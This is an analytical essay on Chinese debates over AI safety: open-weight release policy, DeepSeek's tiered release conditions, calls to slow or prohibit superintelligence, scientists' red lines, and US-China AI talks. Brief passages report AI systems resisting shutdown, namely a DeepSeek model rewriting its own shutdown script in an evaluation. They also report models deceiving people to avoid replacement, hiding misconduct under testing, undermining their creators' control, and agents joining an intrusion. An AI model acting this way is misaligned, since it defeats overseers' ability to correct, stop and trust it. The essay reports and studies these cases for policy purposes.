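Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, which brings them customers and gives China influence abroad. Openness also removes most means of control because, as The Next Web put the case against it, a downloaded model can't be recalled, patched or switched off. Advocates' response to any proposed limit on open weights therefore shows how much of these benefits they would give up for safety.

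In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, answered the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's concerns about open models by arguing that openness helps people find faults. She has a point, because outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they reach through a company's website. But finding a fault doesn't repair the copies already in circulation. Her argument works well for accidents, because a user such as a hospital will install the corrected version, but poorly for misuse, because a criminal who benefits from the fault will keep the old one.

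State media have used it too. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026) ("China's open-weight models gain prominence amid controversy over AI 'escaping control'") uses the Hugging Face intrusion to argue for openness. About 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing took part in the intrusion, and investigators used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse it. Xinhua credits OpenAI with this analysis, although Delangue credited his own team at Hugging Face. Either way, an open model helped the defenders, but the incident does not show how much similar models help attackers.

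#### How Chinese experts argued in 2026

The argument in China about open-weight models is partly about sovereignty. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a discussion held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Gu also acknowledged the danger that nobody can trace a model once others have modified it and passed it on.

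Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at the same meeting. Developers of basic open-source technology would only file with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a negative list of models that developers would be barred from publishing. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems.

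Both proposals are burdensome and fit the Party principle. Chen keeps most technology open by default, so he can present the restrictions as the security half of a balanced policy. But his top tier protects China's national security, so it might not cover a model that could harm foreigners without threatening China. Huang's list comes closer to a general safety rule because it depends on what the model can do.

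Others doubt that limits are needed yet. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale and because the United States already has stronger models. That reasoning holds for a hostile state but is weaker for a criminal group, which might need to run only one copy.

Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law defends openness because he expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. He has also argued for tiered regulation, so he supports openness as a policy but does not demand it for every model.

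#### What limits would cost, and whom

Open release can serve a company's own interests. Zhipu's product director has said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service until the company had earned their trust by being open. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that openness also helps companies that are short of chips, because they struggle to serve many users while training their next models. Users who download the weights supply their own hardware.

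A company with enough chips may lose less by staying closed. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, and Cheung and Wang recount that Alibaba's managers cared more about income from its hosted service, while its engineers wanted full release. Alibaba later published the weights of its top Qwen3.8 model. A limit on open weights might even increase such companies' revenue, though users abroad would lose a free model and China would lose influence.

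Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He doubts that officials fear dissidents running models at home, because the government already watches Chinese cyberspace closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He finds it much more plausible that a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests would change officials' minds.

Chinese officials were considering export controls in July and met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss them, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that the options went as far as barring public release. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls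 as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These proposals show that Chinese officials will consider expensive limits when they see a threat to national security. But export controls only restrict foreigners' access, so they don't prevent a Chinese company from losing control of its own system.

#### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou-founded developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights, published a release policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company still supports openness, arguing that open weights speed up research, support innovation and let outsiders inspect its models. It treats release as a matter of choosing the right channel and conditions for each model.

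DeepSeek assesses four areas separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers based on how a model compares with rival models in each area.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
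| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The L2 approval, plus documented evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

The company will also test models it is considering for open release without the filters it uses on its website, because the released weights do not include those filters. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of cases with the provider's guardrails and 40 per cent without them.

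This policy is much stricter than the 2024 commitments because it includes a condition under which DeepSeek must not publish. Its weakness is that the tiers depend on what others have released. In an invented example, the strongest open model scores 60 for cyberattack ability and DeepSeek's red line is 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs special approval. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the highest open score is 65, so a later model that scores 64 falls into L1. If a careless competitor then publishes a model that scores 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 84 could also count as L1, although it is past the red line.

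Comparing models this way makes sense because publishing a weaker model adds less danger when a stronger one is already freely available. But if every company reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses, so outsiders will struggle to tell how firmly it applies the rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight release in several jurisdictions, also recommends tiers but notes that countries share no standard for setting them.

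### Approval, inspection and computing power

The principle leaves room for mandatory approval before release, even though approval can delay development. China already requires security assessments and algorithm filings for public AI services that can shape opinion, so officials can accept a delay when they think the risk justifies it. So far, they have mostly been concerned with political content. Draft laws by Chinese legal scholars go further, proposing registration or licensing based on a model's capability, its training compute, or its importance to national security and the economy.

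Xiao asks only for common expectations about testing in talks with the United States, not for approval. In November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government could turn shared expectations into its own approval rules without giving the other a say over any particular release.

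Inspection is harder. Sun names verification and the lack of strategic trust as obstacles to arms control, and expects little mutual transparency about nuclear systems in the near term. Wang and Zhu had similarly argued in 2024 that talks on military AI would not soon produce binding limits, partly because inspections are difficult. For civilian AI, Cai Cuihong's principle of reciprocity excludes intrusive audits. James Andrew Lewis, an American expert who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data.

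Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes a cap on the computing power developers may use. The compute thresholds in the Chinese draft laws would only determine which models need more oversight. A developer could exceed them if it accepted the oversight, whereas a cap would forbid the larger model.

### The American proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a paper from the American think tank Center for American Progress, suggested putting the speed of AI development on the agenda. It took up a phrase from an open letter by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems that help build their successors would improve faster than people could understand or control them. The letter did not specify how to slow this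 process.

The think tank recommended five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control

Most of these resemble measures Chinese advocates already support. Xiao wants emergency contact points and a technical working group, and Cai wants a boundary between real dangers and ordinary competition. A post from the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a signal of China's conditions for the talks, made that boundary its first principle. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

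The disagreement is over purpose. Xiao's working group would compare ways of testing models, while the American one would discuss when to slow development. But both could begin with the same work, since governments that want to slow development when a certain danger appears first need a way to detect it.

The think tank argues that Beijing has its own reason to discuss pacing. Party leaders probably believe they can control Chinese laboratories, so they have most reason to fear a system that an American developer released in a hurry. This is plausible, but it explains only why Beijing would want American companies to slow down. CCTV's second principle was that Washington must show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict model releases. On the American side, Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September because "the Chinese won't pause". Each government can cite the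 other as a reason not to move first, even though both might do better by slowing down together.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful about China. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) collects official and expert statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate. The most useful statement for someone who wants stronger limits is from 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

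MIRI's collection supports the claim that Chinese officials have left room for stronger limits. A government that wants a stop button could, without contradiction, agree to rules about when to press it. But none of the officials quoted accepts a cap on computing power, an inspection, or a deadline for stopping anything. MIRI collected only encouraging statements, so the memo leaves out Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security. Among the experts it cites is Xiao, for an April 2025 article on existential risks from AI. Her 2026 lists show that someone can take those risks seriously and still ask only for contact points, testing and careful release.

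### Why the costly measures are missing

Advocates may leave out a measure because it conflicts with the language of development and security, or for other reasons. China's domestic policy helps to tell these reasons apart. If officials already accept a measure inside China, the Party principle can't be the obstacle, and distrust of Washington is a more likely explanation. If companies' views of a measure depend on their business models, commercial interest probably matters. If nobody in authority supports a measure, at home or abroad, it may conflict with the framing itself.

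| Missing from Xiao's and Sun's lists | Position inside China | Likeliest reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Joint emergency exercises | The national emergency plan already covers AI | Distrust |
| Mandatory approval before release | Regulators already assess many public services | Distrust |
| Firm limits on open weights | Some scholars and DeepSeek accept conditions | Commercial and national interest |
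| Inspection of models and data centres | Companies already file information with regulators | Distrust |
| A slower pace of development | Support from some scientists, but not from officials | The framing |
| Caps on computing power | No clear support | The framing and distrust |

These are judgements about motives, and the evidence is uneven. The case for distrust is strongest on inspection, because CCTV demanded third-party audits of American AI companies, so audits are evidently acceptable in principle when others undergo them. Joint exercises would put almost no burden on developers, but they would show each government how quickly the other detects and handles a failure. Xiao and Sun may also simply not have thought of joint exercises.

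Of the measures that advocates leave out, a slower pace is the one whose absence the framing explains best. The Party principle does not logically forbid slowing down, but it contains no settled phrase that advocates can use to ask for it. The scientists who signed calls for a pause or a prohibition had to rely on other reasons or stretch the meaning of "healthy" development.

Caps on computing power are more puzzling, because a cap could favour China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American training run uses 100 units and the largest Chinese one uses 10. A cap of 30 would force the American developer to cut back, while the Chinese developer could still triple its use. Such a cap would be attractive on commercial grounds alone, at least until Chinese companies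 reached it.

But to verify the cap, China would have to let foreigners count the chips in its data centres, including any it may have obtained despite American controls. Advocates would also have to accept that computing power is dangerous enough to restrict on security grounds. The United States justifies its chip controls in much the same way, and Chinese advocates have spent years arguing against those controls.

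## Chinese calls to slow down or prohibit superintelligence

Several prominent Chinese advocates have called for slowing or prohibiting AI development, although the Party principle has no settled phrase for either. Their calls mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, so they would affect almost nothing that Chinese companies sell today.

### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and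 Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Because the prohibition covers development, a company would breach it by building such a system, even without releasing it.

One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Until the two conditions are met, though, the effect is the same as a ban. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or which country's public has to be convinced. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but this does not show what people in China think.

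At least three prominent Chinese figures signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. Neither the institute's newsletter nor its press release mentions Zeng Yi or Xue Lan, but both name only a few of the signatories, so either man may have signed.

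Zhang Peng is the surprising signatory, because he runs a company that competes at the frontier of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading AI companies, and he was the only one of their chief executives to sign. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

His signature may have conflicted little with Zhipu's plans at the time. Three weeks before signing, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, he had called the concept too vague for a specific timeline and expected AI to surpass people by 2030 only in some respects. The conflict may since have grown. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such a model could still be far from superintelligence,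 but AI that improves itself is one way a company might get there.

### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation between Zeng Yi and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, in which Zeng argued for slowing down. *China Daily* published English excerpts on 12 February, with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The two versions differ in ways that affect the argument.

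Peng opened with the October statement, which he described as a call to "postpone" (暂缓) superintelligence. "Postpone" is milder than "prohibition", the word that the English editors restored in quotation marks and qualified with "temporary".

Zeng first distinguished general AI from superintelligence. He described general AI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people could hardly understand or control. This distinction let him ask for restraint on superintelligence without asking China to give up general AI, which researchers are meant to explore under the current five-year plan.

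In the Chinese text, however, his evidence of danger comes from existing models. He cited research in which leading language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested. He asked what people should expect of superintelligence if general AI already behaves this way. The English excerpts omit this passage, so general AI and superintelligence look more separate there than in the original.

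Peng then raised the optimist's argument that superintelligence should be no different from past technological revolutions, which all disrupted society but benefited people once the technology matured and governance caught up. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think for itself. He warned that a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe as its abilities increased, and that it would learn bad behaviour from the record of human conduct online. He therefore wanted officials to apply the Party's "bottom-line thinking" before the danger appeared.

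Zeng went furthest in how he ranked safety. In Chinese he called it the "first principle" (第一性原理) of developing superintelligence, a physics term for the starting point from which everything else follows. The *China Daily* version has "first priority". In both versions he insisted that developers must not lower guardrails for fear that the guardrails will reduce a model's capability. His rule puts safety first when it conflicts with development, whereas the Party principle forbids sacrificing either goal to the other. He also set no upper limit on safety, unlike Zhou Bowen, who warned that AI should not stay above the 45-degree line for long.

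Zeng thought that repeated cycles of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with false information and leaks of private data. He doubted that using human feedback to shape a model's behaviour, the current method of instilling human values, would work on a superintelligence. His ideal was a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. He gave no method for producing such a system or for checking that its morality was real, which makes this the weakest part of the interview. His ideal also fits poorly with the official demand that AI remain under human control, since a machine with its own conscience might refuse an order. According to MIRI, he acknowledged three months later, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

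### Who should slow down

Peng then raised international competition, saying that "some developed countries" were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng answered that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He wanted an international institution that could carry out its decisions.

He also said that some countries have a greater duty than others to prevent reckless development. In the English version, these are "countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly include China, but in the Chinese original they are "developed countries that possess advanced technology" (掌握先进技术的发达国家). China officially counts itself as a developing country, so a reader of *People's Daily* could take the sentence as a criticism of the United States.

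Zeng cited the coordination of development and security only at this point. He presented it and the Global AI Governance Initiative as Chinese ideas that deserve to spread around the world. In the next sentence he concluded that people should "slow down a bit" and get safety right instead of chasing quick results. He did not explain how the principle leads to that conclusion, but citing it first helps his case because it makes slowing down look like something China is recommending to others based on its own doctrine.

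Zeng had asked for more in 2023 than he did in 2026, and official media printed that request too. Besides writing an essay for the *Global Times*, he told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, that a six-month pause on training large models was necessary. He said companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that even six months would not be enough to prepare. That pause would have stopped work that leading laboratories were about to do. His 2026 request is much easier for a Chinese official to accept, because it only asked laboratories to go slightly slower towards a system that did not yet exist.

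### Where general AI ends

Zeng's distinction protects general AI only if developers can tell when a system has become a superintelligence. Suppose there are 100 cognitive tasks and a new system beats every human at 70 of them. It is a superintelligence under the October statement, which requires only "most" tasks, but not under Zeng's definition, which requires superiority in all respects. A company could support both texts and keep working on that system by using Zeng's definition.

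The organisers of the October statement would also exempt less than Zeng does. Hardin recommends controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. Zeng exempts a general tool as capable as a person, and such a tool might do AI research. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. If general AI can build its own successor, a limit on superintelligence has to restrict what general AI may be used for. Xue Lan wants to avoid the self-improvement stage altogether, which would set the limit at that stage.

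### Andrew Yao and the International Dialogues

At the state-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao warned that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). He attributed the danger to both the nature of the machines and malicious people. The warning is conditional on inaction and includes no remedy, so by itself it supports safety research as much as a prohibition.

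A year later Yao told Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that he was concerned because general AI was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional algorithm will give the right answer, but nobody can do this for the general behaviour of a large language model.

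Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and Yoshua Bengio started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The dialogues bring Chinese and foreign scientists together to agree on joint statements. AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, among them Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits. No AI system should:

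- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines

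The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If Yao is right that the guarantees are missing, developers can rely only on tests, which might never satisfy a strict regulator.

The statement's enforcement measures go well beyond the contact points and testing talks that Xiao Qian proposes. Governments would register large models and training runs above a threshold. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. A Chinese company could lose foreign customers if China's rules failed the audit, which is close to the kind of barrier China's 2023 initiative opposes. Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate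 extreme risks*. The organisers report that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement, but do not name the officials or mention any commitment.

The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 focused on deception. Its signatories warned that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after deployment. They also called for an international body to help verify global red lines, and for systems that are safe by design.

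Two employees of CAICT, a state research institute, signed the Shanghai statement, including Wei Kai, the head of its AI institute. This is the closest any of the dialogues came to official backing. But the signatures evidently did not commit CAICT, which four months later classed loss of control over general AI as a "medium-low" risk.

At the London dialogue in April 2026, scientists asked for limits that would take effect sooner. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger tests and a delay in release, and to write these into a "legal compact" rather than rely on promises alone. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models.

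The London text also assigns a particular responsibility for coordination to "the US and China". This wording explicitly includes China, unlike Zeng's "developed countries", and Tsinghua AIR published the text in both Chinese and English. The signatories defended their proposals partly on economic grounds, noting that the Chernobyl disaster still harms the nuclear industry even though modern reactors are far safer.

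| Text | What it would stop or delay | When work could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Systems that cross any of five red lines | When developers show that a system will not cross them |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support |
| Zeng, January 2026 | Hasty development of superintelligence | When safety has a solid foundation |
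| London dialogue, April 2026 | Release of models with dangerous cyber abilities | After testing and repairs |

As the dangers became more immediate, the scientists in the dialogues asked for measures that were easier to carry out. In 2024 they wanted no system to be capable of a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. By 2026 they found that some frontier systems could perform offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and they asked for delayed release rather than a halt to development. They may have judged that a halt was no longer realistic.

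### Why official media can print such views

These advocates are unusually well protected by their standing. Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. An editor takes less risk in printing a warning from one of them than from an unknown researcher. Their publications show that people of this rank can publish on the subject, but are little evidence of what editors would accept from anyone else.

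The content of these calls also makes them easier to publish. Zeng and the October signatories ask the whole world to hold back, so they do not single out any Chinese company or ministry for blame. The dialogue statements are an exception, since they propose tests and registration rules that would apply to Chinese developers as much as to anyone else. But the scientists issued those statements jointly with foreigners, as recommendations to all governments.

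### Replies and official adoption

Chinese critics of slowing down seldom answer Zeng directly. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026) emphasises the many obstacles between general AI and superintelligence. If superintelligence is far off, a prohibition seems less urgent, but it would also be easier to accept, since companies would have little to give up for now.

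In December 2026 the Russian news agency SIA reported that Chinese experts see no need to slow AI and would restrict only systems able to go beyond set parameters. Zeng's position is closer to this than it may seem, because he too would let ordinary AI develop and hold back systems that people cannot control. He and these experts would disagree mainly about whether current research is leading towards such a system.

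*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected American calls to slow AI development. It also reports that in September the minister of state security published an essay on six principal AI risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who hold this view have reason to improve governance but little reason to stop development.

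Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control leaves unclear whether he shares the scientists' fears. Rebecca Arcesati noted in the DigiChina forum that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models. But an essay in the Party's theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested that human control also includes preserving people's judgement and power. A society could lose that kind of control by relying too much on machines, even if they obey.

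In November the same journal, *Qiushi*, came much closer to the scientists' view, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view and saw no change of policy. *Qiushi* accepted the danger Zeng described but, unlike him, did not call for slowing down.

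## What the framing has obtained, and whether it is cover

Besides space in Party newspapers, Chinese advocates of AI safety now have an institution of their own, and Party leaders use some of their vocabulary. In 2026, the Chinese and American governments also agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. It is much harder to establish how far the language of development and security brought about these changes, because advocates had used it for years before the dialogue and both governments had other reasons to talk.

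### An institute that mostly faces outward

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace it to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some leading Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Over the following year, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role, and several websites purported to represent a Chinese institute.

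CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development among so many safety researchers. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Fu Ying wrote that the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry provided that support.

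As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main task was to represent China in discussions with other countries' institutes. It did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab test models, but CnAISDA does not, and nothing in its known structure would let it require companies to submit models before release.

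The framing makes a body like CnAISDA easy to obtain, because such a body places no burden on developers and officials can present it as serving both development and security. But the framing may not be why CnAISDA is weak. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and making CnAISDA a network spared Beijing from choosing between rival groups.

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues think the difference may stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The Chinese order could also be explained by the Party phrase "development and security", which has a fixed order that any Chinese body would copy. The English name departs from that order and brings the association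 closer to the "AI safety institutes" it wanted to join.

### Two versions of the launch document

At the Paris event, CnAISDA shared English and Chinese versions of a six-point proposal for international cooperation. Singer and colleagues reprint both versions, which differ in several places.

| Subject | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| What countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance |
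| Systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Set early warning thresholds | Give early warning (进行预警) |
| What must be safe and controllable | AI technologies | The application of AI technology |
| Information | Combat disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
| Dangerous models | Be able to curb their proliferation and operation | Have the means to curb their distribution and operation |

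The second row matters most. To set a threshold, someone has to decide in advance how capable a system must be to trigger a response, and others can then check whether a model has reached that level. A warning requires no such decision, and whoever gives it can wait until the danger seems obvious. The English text is therefore closer to the capability triggers that scientists later proposed at the London dialogue.

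The rest of the document makes it doubtful that the drafters promised foreigners more than they told Chinese readers. Both versions mention existential risk and call for scientific agreement on red lines. Both also call for a global ability to stop dangerous models from circulating, which goes further than anything Xiao Qian proposed in 2026 and is an awkward demand for a country whose companies publish open-weight models. Drafters who wanted to hide alarming ideas from a domestic audience would probably have removed the reference to human survival first. Loose translation could explain the missing thresholds, but the added "development" in the first row looks more deliberate because it restores the pair that Chinese officials expect to see.

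### From the 2024 plenum to the Politburo

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision included the goal of establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system, which Singer and colleagues call the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The decision listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks the system should cover.

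Later texts filled the gap in different ways. The official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in *People's Daily*, called for research on frontier safety technology and on whether people can control general-purpose models. An advocate worried about loss of control and a regulator worried about privacy could each find a text to quote.

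The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These are more specific than the plenum's goal, because leaders can tell a ministry to build a monitoring system and later ask whether it works. The same measures reappeared in the five-year plan of March 2026 and in Xi's speech that July.

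Singer and colleagues think the session suggests that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The dates allow this, since the association had launched two months earlier. The association itself could not have influenced the plenum, which met seven months before the launch, though its members were already advising the government. The Politburo's word for "warning" (预警) also appears in the Chinese launch document, but Chinese officials use it for floods and epidemics as well, so the shared word is weak evidence of borrowing.

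The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is another possible explanation. It meant that a dangerous capability might first appear in a Chinese laboratory. Leaders who wanted to spread such models through the economy had reason to ask what might go wrong, even if no advocate had raised the subject. Advocates may have supplied the wording for a concern that leaders already had.

### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

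Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Xi and Biden had agreed in California the previous November. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chow reported that the governments had still announced few details two months later. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) nevertheless welcomed the summit for moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

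More details followed on 20 September, when He Lifeng and Scott Bessent met in New York. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026). Bessent wanted the two sides to work on protocols for the main dangers, which he listed as rogue agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. Global Times reported that this round was part of the trade consultations. The Geneva talks were not, and diplomats had led the Chinese delegation there. The change gave AI a more senior Chinese negotiator, but it also meant that AI was discussed alongside tariffs.

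Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### One dialogue with two names

The two governments described the agreement in almost the same sentences but gave the dialogue different names. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gave its purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The Americans expected the next exchange *by* November, and the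 Chinese expected it *in* November.

The governments had not taken up a prohibition on superintelligence, the subject of the October 2025 statement, although the American name sounds as if they had. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so an "SI" session could be entirely about chatbots. According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't contain it. The term would cause trouble for Chinese advocates. Zeng Yi's case for slowing down depends on distinguishing superintelligence from general AI, and a negotiator who used one term for both could not make that distinction.

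"Risks and benefits" is an ordinary English phrase for discussing any technology, and both governments used it, so its resemblance to "security and development" gives little reason to credit the Party principle. The wording could still be useful to China, because a delegation could raise access to chips as a benefit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the same two words but does not mention development rights.

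The agreement matches some of what advocates had asked for.

| Request | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emergency contact points (Xiao) | Agreed, without public rules on staffing or on what counts as an incident |
| A regular technical working group (Xiao) | A dialogue agreed, but no technical group in the published terms |
| Shared expectations for tests before release (Xiao) | On Bessent's agenda, but not in China's public summary |
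| Limits on AI in military decisions (Sun) | Bessent reported a broad agreement |
| No use of AI security to restrict civilian AI (Cai) | Absent from both texts |
| A role for the United Nations (Cai) | China still wants one, but Trump opposes global rules |

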